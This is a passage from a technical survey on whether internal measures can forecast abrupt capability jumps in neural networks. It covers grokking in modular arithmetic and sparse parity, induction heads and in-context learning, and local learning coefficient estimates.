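Parity tasks also show how abrupt drops in loss average out to a smooth curve. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 two-bit parity tasks at once. The loss on each task dropped abruptly at its own time, but the average loss fell over a period 22.6 times as long as the typical drop on a single task. The network tended to learn tasks earlier if they appeared more often in the training data (rank correlation −0.80), so task frequency roughly predicted the learning order without any internal measurements.

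### Sparse parity as a warning system

The measures of parity learning move before behaviour does, which is the first requirement for a warning. However, Barak and colleagues set no threshold at which any of them would trigger a warning, so there is no lead time in steps to report.

The measures require different amounts of knowledge to use. The most general is the critical dimension, from *Two Speeds of Learning*. It is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which a random projection of the network's representations has an even chance of leaving the classes separable by a flat boundary. Lower values mean better-separated classes. The paper applies the measure, with limited training data, to tasks including parities of 3 bits out of 40, which also show grokking in that setting. Across the tasks and networks studied, about 5% to 50% of the critical dimension's total fall on test data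 came before test accuracy began to rise.

| Measure | What the observer needs |
|---|---|
| Size of the relevant weights | The identity of the relevant bits |
| Fourier gap | The relevant bits, and an average over all 2ⁿ strings (32,768 for n = 15) |
| Largest weight movement | The starting weights, and a comparison run on random labels |
| Critical dimension | Labelled examples of the task |

Computing the first two measures requires already knowing the solution. The largest weight movement can be computed without knowing it, but is the hardest to interpret. A rise above the noise level shows that the network is learning something, but not what it is learning or whether accuracy will improve.

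An observer can predict how much training remains only in the idealised network. With k = 3, the share of the run that remains is 1/w, so an observer who measures w = 10 knows that nine-tenths of the training time has passed, even though the error is still 49.97%. That forecast requires knowing both the relevant bits and the growth equation. Barak and colleagues did not try to describe how ρ changes over time in standard networks, beyond noting that it differs clearly from noise, so an observer cannot convert a value of ρ into a number of remaining steps.

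The run on random labels is a first check for false alarms, because no ability can form there. A harder check would use runs on the real task that never succeed. Barak and colleagues had many such runs in their less reliable settings, but did not report whether ρ rose in them too. The comparison with random labels also relies on new strings at every step. On a fixed training set, a network can memorise random labels, which would probably push the weights steadily too.

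## What did reverse-engineering a grokking network reveal?

Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned to add. They worked out its algorithm from the finished network, then measured how much of that algorithm was already present earlier in training. This let them show both that the network was making progress during its plateau and what it was learning, whereas Barak and colleagues could show only that an ordinary network was making progress.

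### Memorising first, generalising much later

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported late generalisation and gave it its name. Its small transformers filled in missing entries in tables of arithmetic operations. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

One table held divisions modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. The network trained on half of the table and got almost all of that half right within 1,000 steps. It barely improved on the other half until step 100,000, and needed nearly a million steps to get almost all of it right.

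The wait depended strongly on the amount of data. For one operation, when the training set held 25% to 30% of the table, removing another 1% lengthened the typical wait by 40% to 50%. Five such cuts would make it roughly five to eight times as long. Some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, never generalised within the training budget, even when the network trained on 95% of the table. Perfect training accuracy therefore doesn't show that a late jump will follow.

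Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition and found that the numbers formed a ring, which Nanda's analysis explains.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them, about 3,830. Each training step used all of these pairs, so one epoch (a full pass through the training data) was one step. Training lasted 40,000 epochs.

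The weight decay setting was 1. The optimiser multiplies this by the learning rate of 0.001, so each step shrank every weight by 0.1%. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

The trained network adds by rotating around a circle, which can be pictured as a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks. At frequency k, the number a sits k × a marks round from the top, so its angle is wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. Sums wrap around at 113 automatically because a and a + 113 have the same position on the dial.

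The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and proceeds in four steps:

1. The embedding, which turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, supplies cos(wₖa), sin(wₖa), cos(wₖb) and sin(wₖb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using
 cos(wₖ(a+b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb)
 and the matching identity for the sine.
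3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute
 cos(wₖ(a+b−c)) = cos(wₖ(a+b))cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a+b))sin(wₖc)
4. The network adds these cosines over several frequencies. The total is the logit of c, a score that the final step converts into a probability.

Step 2 requires products of two inputs, which a weighted sum cannot produce. An attention head can help because it multiplies the information it copies by a share of attention, and both depend on the input. In two of the four heads, the share and the copied information vary mainly at the same frequency, which yields the required kind of product. Step 3 requires only weighted sums because cos(wₖc) and sin(wₖc) are fixed numbers for each answer c.

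For example, 70 + 60 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. At frequency 14, the number 70 has an angle of 242.1° and 60 has an angle of 156.1°. The angles add up to 398.2°, which is 38.2° past a full turn, the same angle as 17.

The main network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table gives the five cosines for the right answer and for three wrong ones. It weights each frequency equally, though the real network's weights differ somewhat.

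| Frequency | 17 (correct) | 18 (1 off) | 25 (8 off) | 33 (16 off) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

With frequency 14 alone, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998 and almost ties with the right answer. Frequency 35 separates the two. With all five frequencies, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 16 away from the right one and trail it by 2.4. To get the same lead from frequency 14 alone, the network would have to make that cosine more than 1,500 times as large, which would take much larger weights.

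### Testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activity throughout the network rose and fell periodically as the inputs changed. They then applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The embedding made substantial use of only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers used five of those six. A weighted sum of cosines at those five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits.

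A close fit could still miss something the network relies on, so the researchers also replaced or removed parts of the computation.

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with formulas that each use one frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the output | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the cosine and sine directions of the key frequencies from the MLP's output | 5.27 |

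Guessing uniformly among the 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than chance without those directions. Keeping only the key frequencies lowers the loss, which suggests that the rest of the output is mostly noise.

Four more networks with different random seeds learned the same algorithm, but each used a different set of three or four frequencies. Removing the key frequencies raised their losses to between 6.5 and 11. The evidence for what the finished networks compute is therefore strong. To find out when the algorithm appeared, Nanda and colleagues applied the same removals to earlier stages of training.

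### Restricted and excluded loss

They split the network's output into the part at the key frequencies and everything else, and measured the loss of each part separately.

- **Restricted loss** keeps only the key frequencies. It shows how well the network would do if it relied on the addition algorithm alone.
- **Excluded loss** removes the key frequencies and keeps the rest. The researchers computed it on the training pairs, where it shows how well the network would do from memory.

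Excluded loss works because memorised answers follow no regular pattern. Their effect on the output is spread across all the frequencies, so removing five of them does little damage. The addition algorithm uses only those five and fails without them.

As the algorithm grows, restricted loss falls because the key frequencies increasingly give the right answer by themselves. Excluded loss rises because the network relies less on memorised answers, so it does worse when the key frequencies are removed. Ordinary training loss barely moves, since the algorithm and the memorised answers together still get every training pair right.

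| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High and flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Falls suddenly |

### Why accuracy waits for the cleanup

The memorised answer is the same as the algorithm's answer on a training pair. On an unseen pair, the memorising weights still affect the output, but they push it towards arbitrary answers.

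Suppose the algorithm gives the right answer a lead of 4 over a wrong answer, while the memorising weights give the wrong answer a lead of 10, so the network gets the pair wrong. If the algorithm's lead grows to 6 and the memorising weights' lead falls to 7, the network is still wrong, but the gap has shrunk from 6 to 1. A small further change makes the answer correct, and this happens for many pairs at around the same time. In Nanda's network, accuracy using only the key frequencies improved before the full network's accuracy did, because the algorithm was already producing correct answers that the leftover memorisation outweighed.

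Weight decay drives the shift from memorisation to the addition algorithm. Even at 100% training accuracy, a network can lower its cross-entropy loss by making its logits larger, which usually takes larger weights, but weight decay penalises large weights. The addition algorithm produces the same logits from smaller weights than memorisation does, so gradient descent and weight decay together favour it. The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup.

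Nanda and colleagues tested this by training without weight decay. The network did not grok and its excluded loss did not rise, so the algorithm apparently never formed. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also produced grokking, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not.

The networks grokked when trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs, and generalised immediately when trained on 60% or more. When trained on 10% or 20%, they had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs.

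### The measures came from the finished network

Excluded loss began to rise about 8,000 epochs before test loss fell. This early rise could be measured only in hindsight, because excluded loss is calculated using key frequencies that came from the finished network and differ between runs.

In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues offer a partial solution, which is to compute excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and take the highest value. This version does not need the finished network, and its curves looked broadly similar. It does require knowing that the solution will consist of a few frequencies, which nobody knew about this task until someone had reverse-engineered a trained network.

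The researchers could not predict when accuracy would rise, because neither measure had a known threshold. All five networks with the original set-up finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times in each.

The run without weight decay is an encouraging check for false alarms, since excluded loss showed no sign of a coming jump and none occurred. The networks trained on only 10% or 20% of the pairs would be a harder test, because they had weight decay and still failed to generalise in the time allowed.

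### Two circuits and a critical amount of data

Predicting whether a network will grok is easier than predicting when it will. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) built a testable theory on the idea that the generalising circuit needs smaller weights. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. In their account, grokking occurs when the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn.

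The researchers first checked that these conditions are enough, using a simulation with two fixed lookup tables whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. The table that generalised took over late, as in grokking. The test loss never fell when they made that table less efficient, and fell straight away when both tables learned at the same speed.

Efficiency also depends on the amount of data. The memorising circuit needs larger weights to store each new training pair, while the addition algorithm handles new pairs without larger weights. There should then be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient, and training should favour memorisation below that size and generalisation above it.

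This theory predicts that a network can lose an ability it has already grokked. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole addition table, then continued training on a smaller part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the pairs left out dropped to almost zero, an effect they call ungrokking. The threshold was the same at every strength of weight decay they tried, which also fits the theory, because stronger decay does not change which circuit is more efficient.

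Near the critical dataset size, a network might settle into a mixture of the two circuits. To test this, the researchers trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, or 12% to 16% of the table. In at least six, accuracy rose late but settled at a middling level, 83% in one case. They call this semi-grokking. Many other networks stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

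In semi-grokking, a generalising circuit forms but accuracy does not make a complete jump. Measuring that circuit alone would probably still trigger a warning. Accuracy depends sharply on the ratio between the generalising and memorising circuits, so a forecast would have to track both.

The theory does not predict when grokking will happen either. Varma and colleagues leave open why the delay grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks, and why generalising circuits develop more slowly than memorising ones. They also acknowledge that their explanation depends on weight decay, whereas the million-step run by Power and colleagues used none. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent is itself biased towards efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay is.

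### Does the measure explain the generalisation?

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, argue that existing measures describe the weights that weight decay produces but don't explain why the network then generalises. In their analysis, weight decay spreads the number embeddings out evenly, which Fourier-based measures detect because an even arrangement is periodic. But an even arrangement is not enough for generalisation, because the network can answer an unseen pair only if training pairs with the same answer lie close enough to it in the table.

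To test this, they trained networks on addition modulo 97. When they trained on a random 30% of the table, accuracy on unseen pairs reached 100%. They then kept a square block of the table out of training and drew 30% of the remaining pairs. Accuracy peaked at 99% with a block about 30 numbers wide, 79% with a block 45 wide, and 57% with a block 60 wide.

Where the training data sits in the table therefore seems to limit what grokking can achieve, and a measure that tracks only the weights could miss that limit. But removing the largest block also shrank the training set from 30% to about 18% of the table, which could account for some of the decline.

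Gu and colleagues propose a simpler measure, the average distance between the embeddings of neighbouring numbers:

MED = (1/p) Σ ‖φ(i+1) − φ(i)‖

Here φ(i) is the embedding of the number i, and p is the modulus. MED can be computed without Fourier analysis or a fully trained network. In tests with four moduli, it rose and fell almost exactly with the test loss. It can therefore track grokking without test data, but it doesn't signal grokking any earlier than the test loss does. In transformers with more layers, MED kept falling while test accuracy swung widely, so a low value does not guarantee good performance.

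It is also unclear what a fall in MED means. In Nanda's main network, four of the five key frequencies place neighbouring numbers more than 90° apart on the circle, so grokking does not bring neighbours close together in angle. MED may fall in this network largely because weight decay shrinks all the embeddings.

### Measures that need only labels

All of these measures rely on the structure of modular arithmetic. *Two Speeds of Learning* instead divides any network into an encoder, which produces the internal representation of an input, and a readout, the final layer that turns that representation into an answer. It tracks each part separately, using only the correct labels.

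The encoder improved gradually. In modular addition, sparse parity and a task on combining permutations, between 20% and 80% of the total fall in the critical dimension of the training examples happened before test accuracy began to rise. This is evidence against the view that a network's representations stay nearly fixed until grokking starts.

The readout was slower to become useful for new inputs. Before the jump, its updates suited the training examples much better than the test examples. This gap closed as grokking finished, and it was much smaller in comparison runs that did not grok. This is consistent with *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, where a newly fitted output layer could answer unseen sums long before the network's own output layer could.

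These measures also showed that late rises in accuracy can have different causes. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on image, language and molecule tasks. *Two Speeds of Learning* re-examined their handwritten-digit example, which used starting weights more than four times the normal size and 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. Test accuracy eventually reached about 80%, although a much simpler method can reach nearly 98% on this task.

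Before that late rise in accuracy, the critical dimension went up and a newly fitted readout became less accurate, so the representation was getting worse. The delay disappeared with ordinary starting weights and more data. The paper therefore calls this case spurious. An alarm set to trigger when the critical dimension fell would have missed the real jump in accuracy.

Some measures also need no labels. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) summarises how a weight matrix's strength is distributed across directions. In 12 runs on addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, several of these summaries changed before accuracy did. The researchers fixed their smoothing rule before checking when the changes occurred, which makes it harder to get an early signal just by choosing a convenient definition. But they pooled the three tasks, so the order might not hold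 for each one. They also note that the summaries may share a cause in the optimisation.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to large language models. When Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers and gave it new examples at every step, training and test loss fell together and no grokking occurred. When they limited it to 700 examples, it grokked. Even with unlimited examples, the loss fell in abrupt steps as the network learned different digits, so a capability jump does not require a long period of memorisation. Barez and colleagues point out that language-model training differs from grokking experiments in dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes through the data, and that no study has shown that the numerical findings apply to language models.

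## Do induction heads form before in-context learning appears, or with it?

In the grokking experiments, small networks trained on the same few thousand examples over and over. The best-studied jump in language models happens early in training on ordinary text, in models that never see the same text twice. These models suddenly get better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads may produce most of this ability. If these heads formed before in-context learning improved, they would give advance warning of it.

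Researchers use the term "in-context learning" in two ways. In the narrower sense, a model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt, such as three English words with their French translations. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning in the broader sense, in which a model's loss falls as it gets further into a text.

### How two heads continue a pattern

One illustration is the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where the tokenizer splits "The Dursleys" into four tokens: The, D, urs and leys. Suppose the phrase has appeared once and the text has reached "The D urs" again. At the first "leys", the previous-token head recorded that the preceding token was "urs". At the second "urs", the induction head's query matches that record, so the head copies "leys" by raising its logit.

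The procedure works for any tokens, including random ones, but it can also make predictions worse. In the same passage, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears, and models became worse at predicting "Potter" there once induction heads had formed.

The induction head reads what the previous-token head wrote, so it must be in a later layer, which is why a standard one-layer transformer does not form the circuit. Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of a different route in GPT-2. An earlier head attends from the second "urs" to the first and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after the first "urs". This route does not use a previous-token head, so an alarm that detects those heads would miss it.

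### Scoring the heads and the ability

To find induction heads, researchers give a model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention that a head gives to the token an induction head should attend to. For a sequence of length n,

score = (1/n) Σ attention from token i to token i − n + 1, for i from n + 1 to 2n

With n = 50, token 60 repeats token 10, so the head should attend to token 11. A perfect induction head scores 1. Olsson and colleagues also require the head to raise the logit of the token it attends to.

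Their in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. The score is negative when context helps, but they usually omit the minus sign. It is measured in nats, the unit of loss when using natural logarithms. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

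### Both change in the same window

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion weights. In-context learning stayed below 0.15 nats at first, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve also had a bump, a short stretch where it fell more steeply than before or after. The standard one-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

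Induction heads form as in-context learning appears, so they give no advance warning of it. A high prefix-matching score shows that a model is acquiring the ability now, much like the training-loss rule that Howe called a nowcast.

Induction heads could still have formed slightly before in-context learning appeared, without the checkpoints showing it. Olsson and colleagues saved the small models every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens, and the change in those models came at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. They had only about 15 checkpoints for the full-scale models, mostly spaced by doubling the number of steps. The four smaller full-scale models have checkpoints at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls inside the 1 to 3 billion window, and a lead of a billion tokens could go unnoticed.

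The in-context learning score also does not capture later progress. After the jump, the score was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion weights, because larger models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. Olsson and colleagues therefore warn that a constant score does not mean the underlying mechanism has stopped changing.

### Do the heads cause the improvement?

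Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together because a third change causes both. Olsson and colleagues suggest one such cause, which is that the model may at this point learn to combine heads across layers in general. That would make induction heads and other useful circuits possible at the same time.

To test the link, they changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. In the "smeared key" design, each head can mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

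k′ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of each token's key comes from that token rather than the one before it. When s is near 0, the key at "leys" is nearly the key of "urs", so one head can find the match without a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual.

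They also removed heads one at a time from trained small models, more than 50,000 times. In models with only attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the jump to the end of training. In small models that also had MLP layers, they thought the evidence only suggested that induction heads were the main mechanism. They did not remove heads from the full-scale models, where the evidence is mostly correlational.

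*What Survives the Reset* (2026) also shifted when induction heads form. Models that started from the weights of an earlier English-trained model formed them sooner than a baseline did. Their advantage in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) peaked at about 30% while only they had induction heads. Most of that advantage disappeared as the baseline formed its own, between about 15 and 30 million words of training. A model with a different starting point gained up to 15% before any model had induction heads, so early improvement can have other causes.

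The evidence is weaker for in-context learning in the narrow sense of learning from examples. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in their largest model that also matched words across languages or followed simple patterns, but these were selected examples. Yin and Steinhardt, as cited in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025), attribute learning from examples to a different set of heads.

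### Why the parts jump together

Since the finished head doesn't form before in-context learning appears, an earlier sign would have to come from one of its parts. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studies which parts matter by holding some of them in their finished state from the start of training, a method called clamping.

Their two-layer transformers received two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then one of the characters again, and had to predict its label. In "A 0 B 1 A", the answer is 0. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the network had to get the answer from the context. It first learned to guess between the two labels shown, and its accuracy stayed at 50% for a long time before jumping to 99.99%.

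| Part fixed from the start | How the network learned the rest |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a jump lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Similar plateau and jump |
| All of the previous-token step, including copying | Sharper jump, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a jump of about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token step and copying the label | Nearly smooth |
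| Finding the right label | Smooth |

Singh and colleagues concluded that three subcircuits interact. One passes each token's identity to the next position, one matches the query to the right place, and one copies the label found there. Earlier researchers had paid little attention to the copying step. The smeared-key design supplies most of the first subcircuit, which may be why it made the jump happen earlier in two-layer models but did not remove it.

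A toy model shows how parts that learn smoothly alone can produce a jump together. Represent the strength of each subcircuit by a single number, a, b or c, and suppose the circuit works when their product is 1. With a squared-error loss, gradient descent gives

da/dt = (1 − abc)·bc

and the matching equations for b and c. If all three start at 0.1, a grows at a rate of about 0.01, because the other two are still too weak for an increase in a to help much. If b and c are fixed at 1, a grows at a rate of 0.9, about 90 times as fast, and approaches its final value without a plateau. The same feedback produced the plateau in the disjoint-PolyNet of Barak and colleagues.

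Checkpoints from a normal training run may not reveal how each part of the induction circuit develops. Singh and colleagues took such checkpoints, gave each one perfect previous-token attention or perfect attention to the right label, and measured the loss. In both cases, the loss still showed a plateau and a jump. Learning was smooth only when they fixed the other parts throughout training, which changes the run being observed.

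Singh and colleagues suggest that short clamped runs might still predict how a change in the data would affect a longer run, because each subcircuit learns much faster alone. Increasing the number of character classes slowed the matching subcircuit but not the copying one, while increasing the number of labels did the reverse. They did not test the idea on a language model.

### Does the previous-token head come first?

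The order in which the parts form varies by setting. In Howe's small transformers, the previous-token head clearly came first. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a simplified model that head comes last.

Their network reads N pairs of items and labels, then one of the items again, and has to give its label. They proved that if all the weights start at zero and each step follows the exact average gradient, training can move the weights in only 19 directions, however large the network is. In experiments, just three of those directions grew large, and training only those three produced nearly the same learning curve. They correspond to the three jobs in the circuit:

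- γ, the strength with which the network outputs the label it retrieves, emerges first, after a time proportional to N.
- β, the strength of the match between the query and the right pair, emerges second, after a time proportional to N².
- α, the attention from each label to the item just before it, emerges last, also after a time proportional to N².

Before training, attention spreads evenly, so the network retrieves an average of everything in the context. That average contains a little of the right label, which is enough for γ to start growing. Each label position also retrieves a trace of its own item, so β can grow next. Once both have grown, better previous-token attention reduces the loss quickly, so α grows too. Doubling the number of pairs makes the process take about four times as long.

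The proof of this order assumes that only these three directions can change, that all inputs are at right angles to one another, and that the query always repeats the last item. Still, the order fits Singh and colleagues' finding that perfect previous-token attention from the start does little to remove the plateau.

The disagreement with Howe likely arises because the preceding token helps to predict ordinary text even without an induction head, so training on such text can produce a previous-token head on its own. In the item-and-label task, that head is useful only as part of the circuit. If so, the previous-token head is an early sign only when it helps predict the training data without the rest of the circuit. It could then also give false alarms, since it could form in a model that never completes the circuit.

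Public checkpoints of larger models are too far apart to show whether induction heads form before in-context learning or with it. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined ten checkpoints from each of three models with about a billion active weights. The estimated number of dimensions used by a head's output rose one or two checkpoints before the head met the test for induction. But this estimate also rises in heads that develop other functions, so it does not show which ability will develop. The heads that first performed induction and those that did so at the end of training overlapped by only about a third, so tracking only the final heads would miss much of the early circuit.

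Even in small models, the induction circuit forms in stages. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports that the two induction heads in a two-layer language model formed several thousand steps apart, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that the circuit develops over two successive stages of training.

### Predicting the timing before training starts

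Aoyama and colleagues predicted when induction heads would form without looking inside the network being forecast. They trained small language models with different batch sizes (B, the number of sequences per update) and context lengths (C, the number of tokens per sequence), and added six public Pythia models with up to 7 billion weights. Across 35 models, the number of updates before induction heads began to form was close to

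U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, induction heads should form after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the context length reduces this to about 1,800 updates, but each update contains twice as many tokens, so the total rises to about 60 million. Longer contexts therefore make induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens.

Model size made no detectable difference. The predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986. When the researchers fitted the formula to four-fifths of the models and tested it on the rest, it usually explained 80% to 90% of the variation.

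The effect of context length appears to contradict Muşat and colleagues, who found that more item-and-label pairs slow learning. Aoyama and colleagues point out that a longer stretch of natural text makes the right token harder to retrieve but also provides more tokens per update and more repeated word pairs. In their experiments, these benefits seem to outweigh the added difficulty, whereas in the item-and-label task a longer context mainly adds distractors.

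The formula may not carry over to other training set-ups. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models with contexts of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per update. For those settings the formula puts the change at roughly 370 million tokens, but they saw it at 1 to 3 billion. The comparison is not entirely fair, because their contexts were four times as long as any used to fit the formula, their learning rate was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens, and they dated the change differently. But the formula has no term for the learning rate, so it would need refitting for a different schedule.

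Whether induction heads form at all depends on the data. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on generated text, varying how often an earlier token reappeared (frequency) and how often the same token then followed it (reliability). At a frequency of 0.1, induction heads formed when reliability was 0.3 or more. At a reliability of 0.1, they never formed, whatever the frequency. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.3 and a frequency of 0.3 with a reliability of 0.1 give the same share of tokens that complete a repeated pair (3%), but only the first produced induction heads. This is probably because copying improves predictions only if it is usually right.

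An internal measure would be worth using for induction heads only if it improved on this formula. No such formula would exist for a new ability, because fitting one requires many runs in which the ability has already appeared.

Aoyama and colleagues also compared induction heads with the model's behaviour at closely spaced checkpoints. Accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence rose slightly later than the heads' prefix-matching score. But the average rank of the right token among all possible tokens improved at about the same time as that score, so much of the heads' apparent lead came from accuracy being an all-or-nothing measure.

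### Several circuits in succession

Induction heads can copy an answer only if it is already in the context. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, studied a task where it is not. Each item has a different label under each of three tasks. The network sees four items labelled under one task and must label a fifth, so it has to infer which task applies. Accuracy rose in three jumps, and a different circuit appeared with each:

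- The first ignores the context and answers from the query alone. With three possible tasks, its accuracy is 30% to 40%.
- The second also uses the labels in the context, but not the items they belong to. Accuracy rises to about 75%.
- The third joins each item to its label, as a previous-token head would, and then uses the pairs to identify the task. Accuracy reaches 100%.

The second circuit works by elimination. In a simpler version with two tasks, each item has two possible labels. If one of those labels appears in the context, it belongs to another item, so the other label must be correct. With K items, K labels and four examples, one of the two labels appears with probability 4/(K − 1), and otherwise the network guesses. The expected accuracy is 79% for K = 8 and 56% for K = 32, and networks restricted to this circuit almost exactly matched those scores.

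Minegishi and colleagues tracked each circuit by its attention pattern. The patterns, including the one that joins items to labels, changed at the same time as accuracy. So in this task, too, the step that resembles a previous-token head gave no clear warning of the change in accuracy.

With two attention heads per layer instead of one, accuracy improved smoothly because the heads learned different circuits in parallel. The attention patterns still changed abruptly, so an alarm triggered by sudden internal changes would have gone off even though accuracy never jumped.

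## Can the shape of the loss landscape show a change nobody was looking for?

Prefix-matching scores and excluded loss work only for mechanisms that researchers already understand. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes how the loss responds when the weights change slightly. The LLC requires only the network, its loss function and some training data.

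In the loss landscape, each setting of the weights is a location, and the loss is its height. Training moves downhill. At a low point, some directions lead uphill while others stay level, for instance because a weight has no effect or changes in two weights cancel out. The more level or nearly level directions there are, the lower the LLC.

### How fast the low ground shrinks

Take a low point w* and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the loss at w*. As the tolerance ε shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks too:

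V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a whole number that equals 1 in the examples below. Two landscapes with a single weight show how the exponent works:

- If the loss is w², the weights within the tolerance run from −√ε to √ε. That range has length 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2.
- If the loss is w⁴, the range has length 2ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4.

Making the tolerance 10,000 times smaller cuts the first range to a hundredth of its length, but the second only to a tenth.

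When the loss is a sum of such terms, one for each weight, their contributions to the LLC add up. A loss of w₁² + w₂² has an LLC of 1, and a third weight that doesn't affect the loss adds zero. A network with d weights can have an LLC of at most d/2, so the LLC is roughly half the number of weights that the solution uses. Researchers therefore also treat it as a measure of complexity.

The LLC does not measure steepness. The loss 100w² rises much faster than w², but both have an LLC of 1/2. Standard measures of curvature detect that difference, but they use second derivatives, which are zero both at the bottom of w⁴ and for a weight with no effect, so they cannot tell those two cases apart.

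### Estimating the LLC by disturbing the weights

Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a network with millions of weights. Hoogland and colleagues used an estimator from earlier work by Lau and colleagues, which measures how much the loss rises when the weights wander near a checkpoint:

λ̂ = nβ · (average L(w) − L(w*))

The average runs over weights w drawn with probability proportional to

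exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The first term in the exponent favours weights with a low loss, and the second keeps the sample near the checkpoint w*. Here n is the number of examples, and β and γ set the strength of the two effects. To draw the sample, a program copies the checkpoint and takes many small gradient steps, adding random noise to each. It records the loss as it goes, averages these losses, subtracts the checkpoint's loss, and multiplies the result by nβ.

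The one-weight examples confirm the formula. Without the term that keeps the weight near the checkpoint, the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴. Multiplying by nβ gives estimates of 1/2 and 1/4.

The main difficulty is that the definition applies only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. The sampler might then move downhill, and the result would no longer measure the volume around a minimum. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training by keeping the sampler close enough to the checkpoint, but they consider why this works an open problem. More recent work, such as *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), treats the neighbourhood of each point along training as its own small statistical model.

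The estimated LLC values themselves are unreliable. In *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) estimated the LLC of one trained network with different sampler settings and got values that differed by orders of magnitude. Most networks have no known exact LLC to check an estimate against, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an earlier theoretical bound can be far from the known values.

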